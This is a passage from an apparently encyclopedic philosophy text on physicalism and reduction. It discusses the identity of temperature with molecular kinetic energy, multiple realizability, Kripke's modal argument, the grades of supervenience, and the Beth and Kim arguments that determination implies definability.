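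This reasoning uses no law connecting brains with pains. Putnam (1967), in *The Nature of Mental States*, uses the example of light to explain how identity differs from mere accompaniment. If light merely accompanied electromagnetic radiation, we could ask what makes it do so, but that question doesn't arise if light is electromagnetic radiation. Likewise, if pains are brain states, there is no question of what makes a pain accompany its brain state. A dualist has to answer that question with a further law.

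Substitution doesn't work in every sentence. Aristotle, who thought the brain was an organ for cooling the body, could know he was in pain without knowing he was in brain state N. Other words in a sentence may need their own reductions. "Pain makes Ann sad" becomes "N makes Ann sad", which is wholly about Ann's brain only if sadness is a brain state too.

### Temperature in a gas

Putnam's model for a discovered identity between properties is the identity of temperature with mean molecular kinetic energy. Kistler (2025) goes through the usual textbook derivation in *The Material Mind*, starting from the idea that a gas exerts pressure because its molecules keep hitting the walls of the container.

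Suppose a box of volume V contains N molecules, each of mass m and moving at speed v. (N now stands for a number rather than a brain state.) As a rough approximation, one-sixth of the molecules are heading towards each wall.

1. In a time t, the molecules that hit an area A of the wall are those heading towards it from within a distance vt. There are (1/6)(N/V)Avt of them.
2. Each one bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes from mv to −mv, and it transfers 2mv to the wall.
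3. The total momentum transferred is therefore (1/3)(N/V)mv²At. Pressure is momentum transferred per unit of area and time, so p = (1/3)(N/V)mv².
4. Multiplying by V gives pV = (2/3)N(½mv²). According to the ideal gas law, pV = NkT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
5. Therefore, ½mv² = (3/2)kT.

If the molecules have different speeds, v² stands for the average of their squared speeds. At 300 kelvin, a warm room temperature, the mean kinetic energy is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. For nitrogen, this corresponds to a speed of roughly 500 metres per second.

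The equation doesn't by itself establish an identity. Kistler points out that it expresses only a proportionality between two quantities, and that multiplying a property by 2/(3k) makes no sense. An identity theorist can reply that k merely converts between two scales for measuring the same thing, as 1.609 converts between miles and kilometres. This reply is reasonable for an ideal gas only if the gas is in equilibrium. A single molecule has kinetic energy but no temperature, and a stream of molecules flying side by side at the same velocity isn't hot just because they are moving fast. Kistler also argues that one can't derive the temperature of a gas from the motions of its molecules using only the concepts of mechanics, because the derivation relies on statistical assumptions about equilibrium. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to deduce facts about temperature from mechanics alone,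 but not for someone who thinks the identity is an empirical discovery.

The identity needs restating for other things that have temperatures. In a very cold solid, quantum effects keep the atoms vibrating even as the temperature approaches absolute zero, so their mean kinetic energy is no longer (3/2)kT. The radiation inside a hot oven also has a temperature but contains no molecules. Its temperature depends on how its energy is spread over frequencies.

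One response is to restrict the identity, so that temperature in an ideal gas is one property and temperature in radiation is another. Physicists also have a more general definition, 1/T = dS/dE, where dS/dE is the rate at which a system's entropy S increases with its energy E. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with the system's overall state. This definition covers gases, solids and radiation, and still refers only to their microscopic states and energies. So a reductionist whose first proposed identity is too narrow can either divide up the higher-level property or look for a more abstract lower-level one, and philosophers have tried both approaches to pain.

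### The octopus and the dollar bill

Multiple realizability is the main reason many philosophers gave up type identity. Putnam argues that anyone who identifies pain with a brain state would have to find a physical-chemical state that a mammal's brain, a reptile's brain and an octopus's brain could all be in. No creature incapable of pain could be in that state, and any extraterrestrial that can feel pain would have to be capable of being in it. Such a state is possible, since mammals and octopuses evolved very similar eyes from different kinds of cells, but Putnam finds it very unlikely. The theory is also supposed to hold for every mental state, so it fails if hunger, for example, is realized by one physical state in mammals and another in octopuses, because hunger would then be identical to neither.

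Putnam proposes that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. A description of the organism's functional organization gives, for each combination of internal state and sensory input, the probabilities that the organism will move into another state and behave in various ways. The description leaves out what the states are made of, so a mammal, an octopus and a being with an immaterial soul could all be in the same functional state. Functionalism therefore doesn't imply that everything mental is physical. Putnam allows that someone could save the brain-state theory by counting "the mammal state or the octopus state" as a single physical state, but he dismisses this as ad hoc. Jaegwon Kim later based an argument on such disjunctive properties.

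Fodor (1974) extended the argument from mental states to the laws of all the special sciences. Elffers (2019), in *Linguistics as a "special science"*, quotes his example of monetary exchanges, which may involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signed cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but physics has no kind that includes all of these events and nothing else.

Fodor argued against Ernest Nagel's model of reduction. On this model, one theory reduces to another if we can deduce the first theory's laws from the second's, together with bridge principles that connect their vocabularies. Suppose it is a law of psychology that hungry animals look for food. In mammals, brain state N₁ constitutes hunger and leads to N₁*, which makes them look for food. In octopuses, N₂ and N₂* play the same roles. We can deduce that an animal in N₁ will look for food, but if we know only that an animal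 is hungry, we can't deduce that it is in N₁. To obtain the general law, we would also need to know that every hungry animal is in N₁, N₂ or some other state on a complete list. Fodor thought that such a list might be endless and that the states on it would not together form a physical kind.

### Replies to multiple realizability

Lewis replies that the octopus is a problem only for an identity claim that covers all creatures. "The capital" refers to Paris when we are talking about France and to Tokyo when we are talking about Japan, but the capital of France is still Paris. In the same way, pain may be one brain state in humans and something else in Martians. These are still type identities, because many people can be in the same state at different times. Kim defends a similar view, on which psychology reduces "locally", one species or structure at a time. Temperature is a precedent, since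 it is one physical property in a gas and another in radiation. Kistler gives another example from cell biology. Many proteins contain a signal that directs them to the right part of the cell, and the sequences that act as signals differ greatly in length and chemistry. Biologists who find out how one of these sequences works have still explained that signal reductively.

This reply leaves unexplained what a human and an octopus in pain have in common. Kistler concludes that local reductions don't identify the higher-level property with any single lower-level one. Lewis agrees that all creatures in pain share a property, that of being in whatever state occupies the pain role for their kind, and that this property is not a brain state. But he can still reduce the fact that an octopus is in pain. If he is right about what "pain" means, the fact is that the octopus is in a state with certain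 typical causes and effects in octopuses, and all of this could be physical. This is fact reduction without identifying pain in general with any one brain state. It requires a base larger than the animal's brain state, because whether the animal is in pain also depends on what that state typically does in animals of its kind.

Even one person's brain changes as she learns or recovers from an injury, so the kinds might have to become very narrow. John Bickle, who defends the reduction of psychology to neuroscience, replies that a gas can have the same temperature at two moments even though its molecules are moving differently, and that this has never prevented a reduction. The comparison is only partly successful, because all those arrangements of molecules have the same mean kinetic energy, whereas it is an open question whether the brains of all hungry animals share a comparable property.

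Some evidence suggests that different species share more neural mechanisms than Putnam expected. Bickle points out that neuroscientists have learned much about human vision by studying macaques, which would be surprising if the mechanisms were very different. Kistler adds that we share basic mechanisms of memory and conditioning even with *Aplysia*, a sea slug. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro also doubt that genuine cases of multiple realization are common, partly because not every physical difference produces one. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour remove corks in the same way, but a corkscrew with levers works differently from one that you just pull. By this standard, hunger in octopuses and humans is a genuine case only if the differences between their brains affect how the brain produces hunger, without making the hunger itself a different psychological state. These points weaken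 the argument from real animals, but they don't show that pain without human brain chemistry is impossible.

In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) distinguishes the claim that physics can explain every higher-level law from the claim that it can explain every particular occurrence that the special sciences can explain. He rejects the common view that multiple realizability refutes both. The claim about particular occurrences seems especially safe. If this octopus's hunger is N₂, the physical effects of N₂ can explain why it went looking for food, regardless of which physical state hunger is in mammals.

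### Davidson's anomalous monism

Other philosophers responded to multiple realizability by keeping only token identity. Lewis thinks this retreat was unnecessary. Donald Davidson, however, had a different reason for accepting token identity without type identity, and his view is called anomalous monism. His argument has three premises:

1. Some mental events cause physical events. For example, Ann's desire to stay dry causes her umbrella to open.
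2. If one event causes another, some strict law (a law without exceptions) covers the two events.
3. There are no strict laws that connect mental events, described as mental, with each other or with physical events.

By the first two premises, a strict law covers Ann's desire and the opening of her umbrella. By the third, this law can't describe her desire as a desire. Davidson thinks only physics has strict laws, so the desire must also have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains, earlier identity theorists needed evidence of laws connecting mental and physical properties before they could identify particular events. Davidson's argument instead depends on there being no such laws.

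Davidson denies that there are strict laws about beliefs and desires because we attribute these states by standards that have no counterpart in physics. For example, we interpret Ann as wanting to stay dry partly because this makes sense of her beliefs and behaviour. Both this premise and his premise that causation requires strict laws can be challenged. Physicists might not have exceptionless laws for every case of causation, and if causal laws can have exceptions, a law that mentions desires might be good enough.

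Anomalous monism therefore reduces entities without reducing facts, since Ann's desire is a brain event but being a desire to stay dry is not a physical property. Token identity, the claim that every mental event is a physical event, also doesn't entail determinationism. It doesn't follow from token identity that two physically identical events must both be desires to stay dry. Similarly, even if every banknote is a piece of paper, two identical pieces of paper need not both be banknotes, since one might be a perfect forgery. Davidson did hold that the mental supervenes on the physical, but this is a further claim that doesn't follow from token identity.

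### Kripke's argument

Place and Smart thought that sensations merely happen to be brain processes. In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that identity is always necessary. Everything is necessarily identical to itself, so a is necessarily identical to a. If a = b, whatever is true of a is also true of b, so a is necessarily identical to b.

Some identity statements still seem contingent. "The number of moons of Mars is 2" could have been false, but that is because the description "the number of moons of Mars" would have referred to 3 if Mars had had three moons. Kripke calls a term rigid if it refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which it refers to anything. If "pain" and "N" are both rigid, then "Pain is N" is necessarily true if it is true at all. Yet it seems there could have been pain without N, or N without pain.

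Kripke argues that the identity theorist can't explain away the apparent possibility of pain without N as we can explain away the apparent possibility of heat without molecular motion. In the case of heat, he thinks we are really imagining something else that causes the sensation of heat in us, and such a thing would not be heat. But if something feels exactly like pain, it is pain. Kripke concludes that the identity theorist needs some other way to show that the apparent possibility of pain without N is an illusion, and he doubts that there is one.

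Lewis denies that "pain" is rigid. He asks us to recall being in severe pain, and then to imagine a situation as similar as possible in which a different state occupied the pain role and we were in that state instead. If "pain" were rigid, we would not have been in pain in the imagined situation, so it should be very easy to tell the two apart. Lewis thinks we couldn't do so without a laborious investigation. On his view, "pain" is nonrigid, like "the number of moons of Mars", and "Pain is N" can be contingent. He admits that his opponent could resist this argument, for example by holding that the state occupying the pain role is not physical.

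If "pain" is rigid, then pain is identical to N only if it is necessarily N. The identity is therefore false if a creature could feel pain without being in N, even if multiple realization never actually occurs.

The most common physicalist reply to Kripke accepts that the identity is necessary and offers a psychological explanation of why it seems contingent. We can think of pain by feeling it or remembering how it felt, and we can think of N through a neuroscientific description. We cannot get from one way of thinking to the other by reflection alone, so we can imagine pain without imagining N even if they are the same state. Smart had already argued similarly that although he could imagine being turned to stone and still having aches, he could also imagine that lightning is not an electric discharge, which it is. If this explanation is right, pain and N would seem separable even if they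 were identical, so this appearance is not strong evidence that they are distinct. It is not evidence that they are identical either, since they would also seem separable if dualism were true.

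## Determination without reduction

Someone who rejects the identity theory can still hold that the physical facts fix the mental facts. Hellman and Thompson's 1975 physicalism is one such position, since they took its principles of exhaustion and determination to be compatible with the failure of reduction. They regarded the principles as very general empirical hypotheses that scientists might one day have to revise.

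### Exhaustion and determination

The exhaustion principle, as quoted in *Ontological Physicalism and Property Pluralism*, is that "everything concrete is exhausted by basic physical objects". A tree is not a basic physical object, but it is made entirely of such objects. An immaterial soul would be a counterexample. The principle leaves open whether being a tree is a physical property.

Principles of determination and principles of exhaustion are independent. According to parallelism, minds and bodies are distinct and never affect each other, but they keep in step like two clocks set to the same time. If they keep in step in every situation that counts as possible, the facts about bodies fix the facts about minds even though minds contain nothing physical, so determination holds and exhaustion fails. Exhaustion, like token identity, can also hold without determination, since every pain might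 be a brain event even if two physically identical brain events could differ in whether they hurt.

### Fixing truth, fixing reference and defining

Hellman and Thompson made these ideas precise with the notion of a structure from mathematical logic. A structure is a collection of objects together with an assignment of objects, or sets of objects, to the words of a language, so that each sentence is true or false in it. Let B be the lower-level vocabulary and A the higher-level vocabulary, and let α be the class of structures that represent scientifically possible situations. We write I|B for what remains of structure I when we ignore every word outside B. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, discusses their definitions, which come to this:

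- **Determination of truth:** for all I and J in α, if the same sentences are true in I|B and J|B, then the same sentences are true in I|A and J|A.
- **Determination of reference:** for all I and J in α, if I|B = J|B, then I|A = J|A.
- **Reduction (explicit definability):** for each predicate P in A, there is a formula φ in the vocabulary B such that ∀x(Px ↔ φ(x)) is true in every structure in α.

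Truth can be determined even when reference is not. Imagine a universe of two exactly similar spheres, and let α contain one structure in which "chosen" applies only to the left sphere and another in which it applies only to the right one. If the language can't distinguish left from right, the same sentences are true in both structures, including "Exactly one sphere is chosen", but the physical vocabulary doesn't fix which sphere "chosen" applies to.

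Reference can also be determined when truth is not. Let α contain only two structures, the rational numbers and the real numbers, each with its usual order. Let "blue" apply to everything in the first structure and nothing in the second. The structures contain different objects, so they do not agree on B, and determination of reference holds trivially. Determination of truth fails because the same first-order sentences about order alone are true in both structures, but "Everything is blue" is true only in the first.

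Explicit definability implies both kinds of determination, because we can replace each higher-level predicate with its definition. Hellman and Thompson's position requires that both kinds of determination can hold without explicit definability.

### Arithmetical truth

Their 1977 example is a truth predicate for arithmetic. The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and its variables range only over the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. We can assign every sentence a number. If "0" is 11, "S" (for "the successor of") is 12 and "=" is 15, then "0 = 0" has the code 111511, and the false sentence "S0 = 0" has the code 12111511.

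We now add a predicate "True" that applies only to codes of arithmetical sentences. We require that each sentence's code is True if and only if the sentence holds. For example, 111511, the code of "0 = 0", is True if and only if 0 = 0. Let α contain every structure that has the ordinary numbers and meets all these requirements.

In these structures, addition and multiplication fix what "True" applies to. They settle equations such as "2 + 3 = 5" directly. The truth of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends on whether its parts are true, and "For every x, ..." is true if and only if the part after "For every x" holds for 0, 1, 2 and so on. So if two structures in α agree on the arithmetical symbols, they agree on every arithmetical sentence, and therefore on which codes are True.

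Tarski's theorem is that no formula of arithmetic applies to exactly these codes. We can prove it as follows.

1. Suppose that some arithmetical formula T(x) holds of exactly the codes of true arithmetical sentences.
2. If n is the code of a formula with one free variable, let d(n) be the code of the sentence we get by putting the numeral for n in place of that variable. A computer could calculate d(n) from n, and Gödel showed that addition and multiplication are enough to express any such calculation.
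3. So there is an arithmetical formula H(x) that holds of n if and only if T does not hold of d(n).
4. H(x) has a code too. Call it h. Putting the numeral for h into H(x) gives the sentence H(h), whose code is d(h).
5. By step 3, H(h) is true if and only if T does not hold of d(h). By step 1, this means that H(h) is true if and only if H(h) is not true, which is a contradiction.

The base therefore determines the reference of "True" without defining it. This result depends on what α contains. The first-order axioms also have nonstandard models, the series with extra items mentioned earlier. Some of these items behave like codes of infinitely long sentences, and our requirements don't settle whether "True" applies to them. If α included such models, two of them could agree about addition and multiplication but differ about "True". Hellman and Thompson exclude nonstandard models because they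 don't represent real scientific possibilities. This also keeps Beth's theorem, which implies under certain assumptions that whatever is determined is definable, from applying to their view.

It isn't obvious that the example gives us higher-level *facts* distinct from every lower-level fact. "111511 is True" is equivalent to "0 = 0", and every other statement that a particular sentence is true has an arithmetical equivalent too. Tarski's theorem shows that no single formula works for all of them, and we would need one to translate generalisations such as "Every theorem of this system is True". A reductionist can also enlarge the base by quantifying over sets of numbers as well as numbers. This makes arithmetical truth definable, although truth in the enlarged language is still undefinable in that language. Butterfield accepts that the example is a case of determination without definition,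 but he doesn't think "True" stands for a novel property.

Hellman and Thompson also gave an example from physics. If two closed systems of particles are alike in all microscopic respects, they pass through the same sequence of microscopic states, so they enter regions of high entropy at the same times. The microscopic facts thus fix the entropy. But if the microscopic theory lacks the mathematics needed to measure the size of a region of possible states, it can't define entropy. Butterfield broadly agrees, but notes that once we add this mathematics to the microscopic theory, the statistical mechanics of systems in equilibrium follows by definition, provided it leaves out one disputed hypothesis. He also objects that Hellman and Thompson don't specify what counts as a microscopic respect. Unless defenders of determination specify the base in advance, they can keep adding to it until it fixes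 any fact they choose, which makes their thesis trivial.

### Weak, strong and global supervenience

Philosophers more often state determination by comparing possible worlds. Let (x, w) ≈B (y, v) mean that x in world w has the same B-properties as y in world v. Let w ≅B v mean that some one-to-one pairing of the things in w with the things in v preserves all B-properties and B-relations.

| Grade | Condition |
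| --- | --- |
| Weak | For every w and all x and y in w: (x, w) ≈B (y, w) → (x, w) ≈A (y, w) |
| Strong | For all w and v, every x in w and every y in v: (x, w) ≈B (y, v) → (x, w) ≈A (y, v) |
| Global | For all w and v: w ≅B v → w ≅A v |

Strong supervenience implies weak supervenience, since v may be the same world as w. To see how they differ, suppose that in one world everyone in brain state N is in pain, and that in another world people are in N but nobody is ever in pain. Within each world, people with the same brain states are alike in whether they are in pain, so weak supervenience holds. Strong supervenience fails because people in N are in pain in the first world but not in the second.

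Properties that depend on a thing's surroundings can supervene globally without supervening strongly. Suppose a Game of Life grid contains two gliders of the same shape, one east of the other, and the B-properties of a glider concern only its own cells. The gliders have the same B-properties, but only one is the easternmost glider, so both strong and weak supervenience fail. Global supervenience can still hold, because any other grid with the same arrangement of cells also has an easternmost glider in the same place.

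This gap depends on what we count as a B-property. If having no glider further east is a B-property, the two gliders no longer match. *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong* argues that for a large class of properties all three grades are equivalent.

Kim objected that global supervenience is too weak to capture dependence. If two worlds differ physically only in the position of one hydrogen atom in deep space, they aren't physical duplicates, so global supervenience allows one to contain minds and the other none. *In Defense of Global Supervenience* (Paull and Sider 1992) argues that Kim's arguments against it are unsound. Robert Stalnaker responds, and Butterfield agrees, that "one should not define materialism so that there cannot be silly versions of it". This seems right, since a thesis can be silly in some worlds and still be what physicalists have in common. Strong supervenience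 doesn't rule out similar cases anyway. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it allows one man to be conscious and another not, merely because only one of them is wearing aftershave.

Another version of strong supervenience uses □ for "necessarily". For every A-property F:

□∀x[Fx → ∃G(G is in B ∧ Gx ∧ □∀y(Gy → Fy))]

In words, anything that has F has some B-property that guarantees F. The formula with □ therefore implies that a ghost with no physical properties has no mental properties either, because it has no physical property to guarantee them. The version in the table allows such ghosts to have mental properties, but requires any two of them to match mentally because they match physically.

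### Functional realization

Supervenience doesn't explain how one property can guarantee another that is distinct from it. Functional realization is one account of how it can. A functional property is the property of having some other property that plays a certain role. The property that plays the role realizes the functional property.

For example, let a pill be soporific if it has some chemical property that makes people who swallow it sleepy:

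x is soporific ↔ ∃P(P is a chemical property ∧ Px ∧ P makes people who swallow x sleepy)

Some antihistamines make people sleepy by blocking histamine receptors in the brain, while barbiturates do so by strengthening the effect of another chemical, GABA. If a pill contains enough of such an antihistamine, and such antihistamines make people sleepy, it follows that the pill is soporific. We don't need a further law connecting chemistry with being soporific. But being soporific isn't the same property as containing an antihistamine, because a barbiturate pill is soporific without containing one.

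As with pain on Lewis's account, the base has to include more than the thing that has the property. An exact duplicate of the antihistamine pill might not make anyone sleepy if people had no histamine receptors.

A reductionist can accept all this and still claim that the fact is a lower-level one. According to Poland (1983), in *Problems and Prospects for the Physicalist Program in Science*, Hartry Field proposed that bridge laws between sciences could include definitions of this kind, which quantify over physical properties. If we can describe the role entirely in physical terms, "This pill is soporific" states a physical fact, though a less specific one than "This pill contains an antihistamine". The definition above isn't yet entirely physical, since "sleepy" needs its own definition. Poland left open whether such definitions would preserve the special sciences' explanations. So functional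 realization gives us good reason to think that higher-level properties are distinct from their realizers, but a nonreductionist needs a further argument that higher-level facts are distinct from all lower-level facts.

Poland also thinks that physicalists who settle for determination expect too little of science. He reads Quine, Davidson, Fodor, and Hellman and Thompson as agreeing that physicalism requires only that every individual be physical and that all phenomena depend on physical phenomena. On this view, physicalists don't have to derive psychological laws from physical ones or explain anything psychological in physical terms. Poland objects that physicalists wanted a unified system of explanation, and that their programme could meet these standards without producing one. This is a good objection to determination as a complete statement of what physicalists want, but it is no reason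 to think determination is false.

### Post's nonreductive physicalism

Post (1987), in *The faces of existence*, extends the position well beyond the sciences. He argues that physicalism is compatible with objective values, irreducible subjective experience and even theism. On his account of values, two worlds with the same physical truths can't differ in which acts are wrong, even if no physical predicate picks out the wrong acts. He holds that physical truth determines all truth, but that physics is one domain of truth among others.

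*Post-physicalism and Beyond* (House and McDonald 1992) sets out Post's principles. The first is that everything is either an abstract mathematical object or a concrete physical thing. The second, roughly weak supervenience, is that no two things in a world differ without differing physically. The third, a global principle, is that if the same physical sentences are true in two physically possible worlds, the same nonphysical sentences are true in both. Post separates the last two because he thinks either could hold without the other. House and McDonald see little gain in this and treat them as rough synonyms, but the cases of the gliders and of people in N who feel no pain suggest that Post was right to distinguish them.

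House and McDonald have a better objection to Post's inventory of what exists. Post allowed mathematical objects into it in case physics turned out to need them. They reply that if ghosts turned up, a physicalist could similarly declare that everything is "spiritual-mathematical-physical". They also think Post shows only that his claims are logically compatible, and they find his notion of determination too general. Post relies on connective theories to find out whether one domain determines another. These theories combine a theory of the determining domain with auxiliary assumptions and principles linking the two vocabularies. But he supplies no such theory for his own example of Chaco Canyon, where it would have to relate culture to geology.

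### Dualists with strict laws

A common objection is that supervenience is too easy to satisfy. A dualist who believes in strict laws linking brain states to experiences can accept it, provided that α contains only situations in which these laws hold. If the laws also hold in the other direction, so that people are in pain if and only if they are in N, then "in N" is an explicit definition of "in pain" by Hellman and Thompson's standard. The exhaustion principle excludes a dualist who believes in souls, but not one who believes only in nonphysical properties. In *Breakwater*, Post complains that John Bickle accuses nonreductive physicalists, such as Post himself, of being property dualists of this sort.

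The usual reply is to require more than a lawful connection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* notes that a supervenience claim might hold because of causal laws, logic, or metaphysical necessity. A claim is metaphysically necessary if it would have been true however things had gone, even under different laws of nature. A physicalist can affirm that the mental supervenes on the physical with metaphysical necessity, but a dualist who thinks there could have been zombies must deny it.

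Most physicalists think their view is true but could have been false, so they allow that there could have been a world physically just like ours but with a ghost added. They therefore claim only that any physical duplicate of our world *with nothing added* is a duplicate in every respect.

This reply excludes the dualist who thinks zombies are possible. It doesn't exclude one who thinks the laws linking brains to experiences could not have been different, because on her view the experiences also follow with metaphysical necessity. The reply also makes determination harder to test. Experiments can show that brains and experiences go together under our laws, but they can't directly show that the two would go together under other laws.

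### Is determination one-way?

Another complaint is that supervenience has no built-in direction. If the physical is more basic than the mental, it seems the physical should determine the mental and not the other way round. Kim argued that determination is always one-way, because if F determines G, things have G in virtue of having F and never have F in virtue of having G.

Post (2000), in *Is Supervenience Asymmetric?*, rejects this conclusion. Suppose that the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a cup of coffee determines the coffee's temperature, and that temperature is identical to mean kinetic energy. We can then swap the two terms, so the temperature also determines the mean kinetic energy. Determination therefore can't be one-way in every case. Even nonreductive physicalists have to accept this, because they think that *some* higher-level properties are physical properties.

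Post points out that two distinct properties might always go together as a matter of law, and each would then determine the other, so mutual determination does not require identity. Metaphysical necessity does not make determination one-way either. If temperature is mean kinetic energy, this is necessarily so, and each determines the other in every possible world.

Post also attacks Kim's reason for thinking that determination is one-way. Physicalists need determination to be transitive (if F determines G and G determines H, then F determines H) because nobody has connected quantum physics directly with psychology. The evidence comes from shorter steps, such as from quantum physics to quantum chemistry, then to biochemistry and then to cell biology. But Post argues that explanation isn't transitive. Suppose one property explains another if it makes the other at least 60% likely. Then P may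 make B 60% likely, and B may make N 60% likely, while P makes N only 36% likely (if P leads to N only by way of B). So if determination always brought explanation with it, determination wouldn't be transitive either.

Determination is supposed to leave nothing to chance, so probabilities are a doubtful model for it. Post's better example is a theory linking biochemistry with cell biology, which explains a great deal partly because researchers in each field use the other to suggest and test hypotheses. He doubts that a theory linking quantum physics directly to cell biology would ever do this as well. Kim could reply that whether a cell has a property in virtue of its quantum states doesn't depend on how useful physicists and biologists find each other's work. I think this reply weakens Post's argument from transitivity but doesn't affect the argument about the coffee.

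Post still thinks the physical comes first. "Less than or equal to" isn't a one-way relation, since every number is less than or equal to itself, but 1 is less than or equal to every positive integer, and no other positive integer is less than or equal to 1. Similarly, the physical facts as a whole may determine all the mental facts without the mental facts determining all the physical ones. According to Post, this asymmetry is a discovery about the world, not a consequence of what "determine" means. He traces the explanatory priority of physics to theories that explain temperature in terms of molecules and not the reverse. Philosophers who want the direction to belong to the relation itself, regardless of anyone's theories, usually turn from supervenience to grounding.

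## Whether determination implies reduction

Critics argue that nonreductive determinationism is unstable. If the base fixes a higher-level property, they say, we could in principle define that property in the vocabulary of the base, and would have no reason to count it as something further. One version of this argument relies on a 1953 theorem by the logician Evert Beth, and another on an argument by Kim about supervenience.

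### Beth's theorem

Let T be a theory in first-order logic, whose variables range over objects but not over sets or properties, and let its vocabulary consist of a base vocabulary B and one further predicate P. A model of T is a structure in which every sentence of T is true. T defines P implicitly if any two of its models that have the same objects and agree on B also agree on P. Hellman and Thompson call this determination of reference. T defines P explicitly if it implies ∀x(Px ↔ φ(x)) for some formula φ in the vocabulary B.

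Beth's theorem is that if a first-order theory defines a predicate implicitly, it also defines it explicitly. For example, suppose a theory's axioms are that everything with a heart is a zog, that every zog has a kidney, and that everything with a kidney has a heart. None of these axioms is a definition of "zog", but together they fix what the word applies to, and they imply that something is a zog if and only if it has a kidney.

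According to van Benthem's *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026), Beth arrived at the theorem by thinking about Padoa's method for showing that a term has no definition. The method is to find two models that agree on B but differ on P. Beth's theorem guarantees that such models exist if a first-order theory gives P no explicit definition.

The proof uses two other theorems about first-order logic. By the compactness theorem, whatever follows from a set of sentences follows from finitely many of them. By William Craig's interpolation theorem, if X implies Y, there is a sentence I, containing only vocabulary that X and Y share, such that X implies I and I implies Y.

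1. Make a copy T′ of T by writing a new predicate P′ wherever T has P. Leave the vocabulary B as it is.
2. Since T defines P implicitly, P and P′ apply to the same things whenever T and T′ are both true. So T, T′ and Pa together imply P′a, where a is a new name.
3. By compactness, finitely many sentences of T and T′ are enough for this. Let θ be a conjunction of sentences of T that includes all the ones we need, and let θ′ be its copy. Then θ ∧ Pa implies θ′ → P′a.
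4. P′ does not occur in θ ∧ Pa, and P does not occur in θ′ → P′a. By interpolation, there is a formula φ(a), with no vocabulary except B and the name a, such that θ ∧ Pa implies φ(a) and φ(a) implies θ′ → P′a.
5. So T implies Pa → φ(a). If we change P′ back to P, we also find that T implies φ(a) → Pa. Since a could name anything, T implies ∀x(Px ↔ φ(x)).

In the example, φ(x) can be "x has a kidney".

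*On the Emergence of Time in Quantum Gravity* credits Hellman and Thompson with first spelling out the threat this theorem poses to supervenience. They reply that the theorem applies only if α, their class of scientifically possible structures, contains every model of some first-order theory. That condition fails when α leaves out nonstandard models, as it does in their example of arithmetical truth.

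A simpler case with the same structure is whether most of the switches on a finite panel are on. The states of the switches fix the answer. But suppose the base vocabulary contains only "on", identity and the usual logical words, with variables that range over the switches on a panel. A sentence with at most q nested quantifiers can't distinguish a panel with q switches on and q + 1 off from a panel with q + 1 on and q off. So no single sentence is true of exactly the panels with most of their switches on. Beth's theorem doesn't apply, because no first-order theory has exactly the finite panels as its models. By compactness, a theory true of arbitrarily large finite panels is also true of some infinite ones.

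The reply has a cost, however. Nonreductionists need some way to say which structures represent real possibilities, and they might do so in second-order logic. A reductionist can then use second-order logic too. If a single axiom θ(P) fixes what P applies to, we can define P as follows:

Px ↔ ∃X(θ(X) ∧ Xx)

In words, x is P if and only if x belongs to a set that satisfies the axiom in place of P. Since only one set does so, the definition is correct and doesn't contain P. But it only repackages the theory we started with, so it wouldn't help anyone who wanted to know what physical property P is.

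Even where Beth's theorem applies, it doesn't limit the length of the definition. Butterfield uses this to explain why the theorem seems to conflict with our intuition that no physical definition of a mental property is possible. Nobody can be so sure of that if the definition may be a billion pages long.

### Kim's argument

Kim's argument starts from strong supervenience, the claim that any two possible things with the same base properties have the same higher-level properties. It assumes nothing about first-order theories. In one of Butterfield's examples, whether a picture is well composed supervenes on its physical properties, such as having magenta in the top left corner. If this is a case of strong supervenience, we can argue as follows.

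1. Take any possible picture that is well composed. Form its complete physical description by joining with "and" every physical property that it has and the negation of every physical property that it lacks.
2. By strong supervenience, any possible picture that fits this description is well composed.
3. Do the same for every other possible picture that is well composed, and join all the descriptions with "or". Call the resulting property D.
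4. Every well-composed picture fits its own description, so it has D. Every picture that has D fits one of the descriptions, so by step 2 it is well composed.
5. Necessarily, then, a picture is well composed if and only if it has D.
6. If combining physical properties with "not", "and" and "or" always yields a physical property, D is a physical property.
7. If properties that necessarily apply to the same things are identical, being well composed is D.

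There may be infinitely many ways to be well composed, in which case D will be infinitely long. Butterfield follows Nagel in treating reduction as deduction with the help of definitions. Because such definitions may be infinitely long, he treats supervenience as a weakened form of reduction that allows them too.

Many physicalists accept only global supervenience, to which Kim's argument doesn't directly apply. A physical duplicate of Ann might live in a world without gold, and so not share her thoughts about gold. *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility* (Leuenberger 2018) describes how Frank Jackson and Robert Stalnaker extended the argument to such cases. Ann, unlike her duplicate, has the property of being such that something has a nucleus with 79 protons. If we add all such definable properties to the base, the global supervenience of thoughts on the old base implies their strong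 supervenience on the new one, and Kim's argument then applies.

Leuenberger objects that the properties we add must form a set, and that they do so only if there is a limit to how many things a possible world can contain. He thinks there is no limit, because any possible object could have had any number of duplicates. He concludes that some properties supervene globally but have no definition, not even an infinitely long one. This is a gap in the argument, but nonreductive physicalists shouldn't rely on it too heavily. The argument still works if we consider only worlds up to some fixed size, however large, and it would be strange if the reducibility of human thoughts depended on larger worlds.

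### Jade and triangles

A disjunction like D may be unfit for scientific laws. Kim's example, from 1992, was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose every piece of jade tested so far was green, and all of them were jadeite. These samples give us little reason to expect nephrite to be green, so they don't support the claim that all jade is green. Kim thought pain is similar if it is one physical state in humans and another in octopuses, so he expected only local reductions of it.

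This helps nonreductionists less than it may seem to. The possible creatures that are in pain are exactly those in one of the corresponding physical states. If these creatures are too different for any law to cover the disjunction of those states, it is hard to see how a law could cover pain. Nonreductionists can reply that creatures in pain have something in common that isn't apparent from a list of their physical states, such as the causal role of the state they are in. But then they have to explain what it is, and a reductionist can try to describe it in physical terms.

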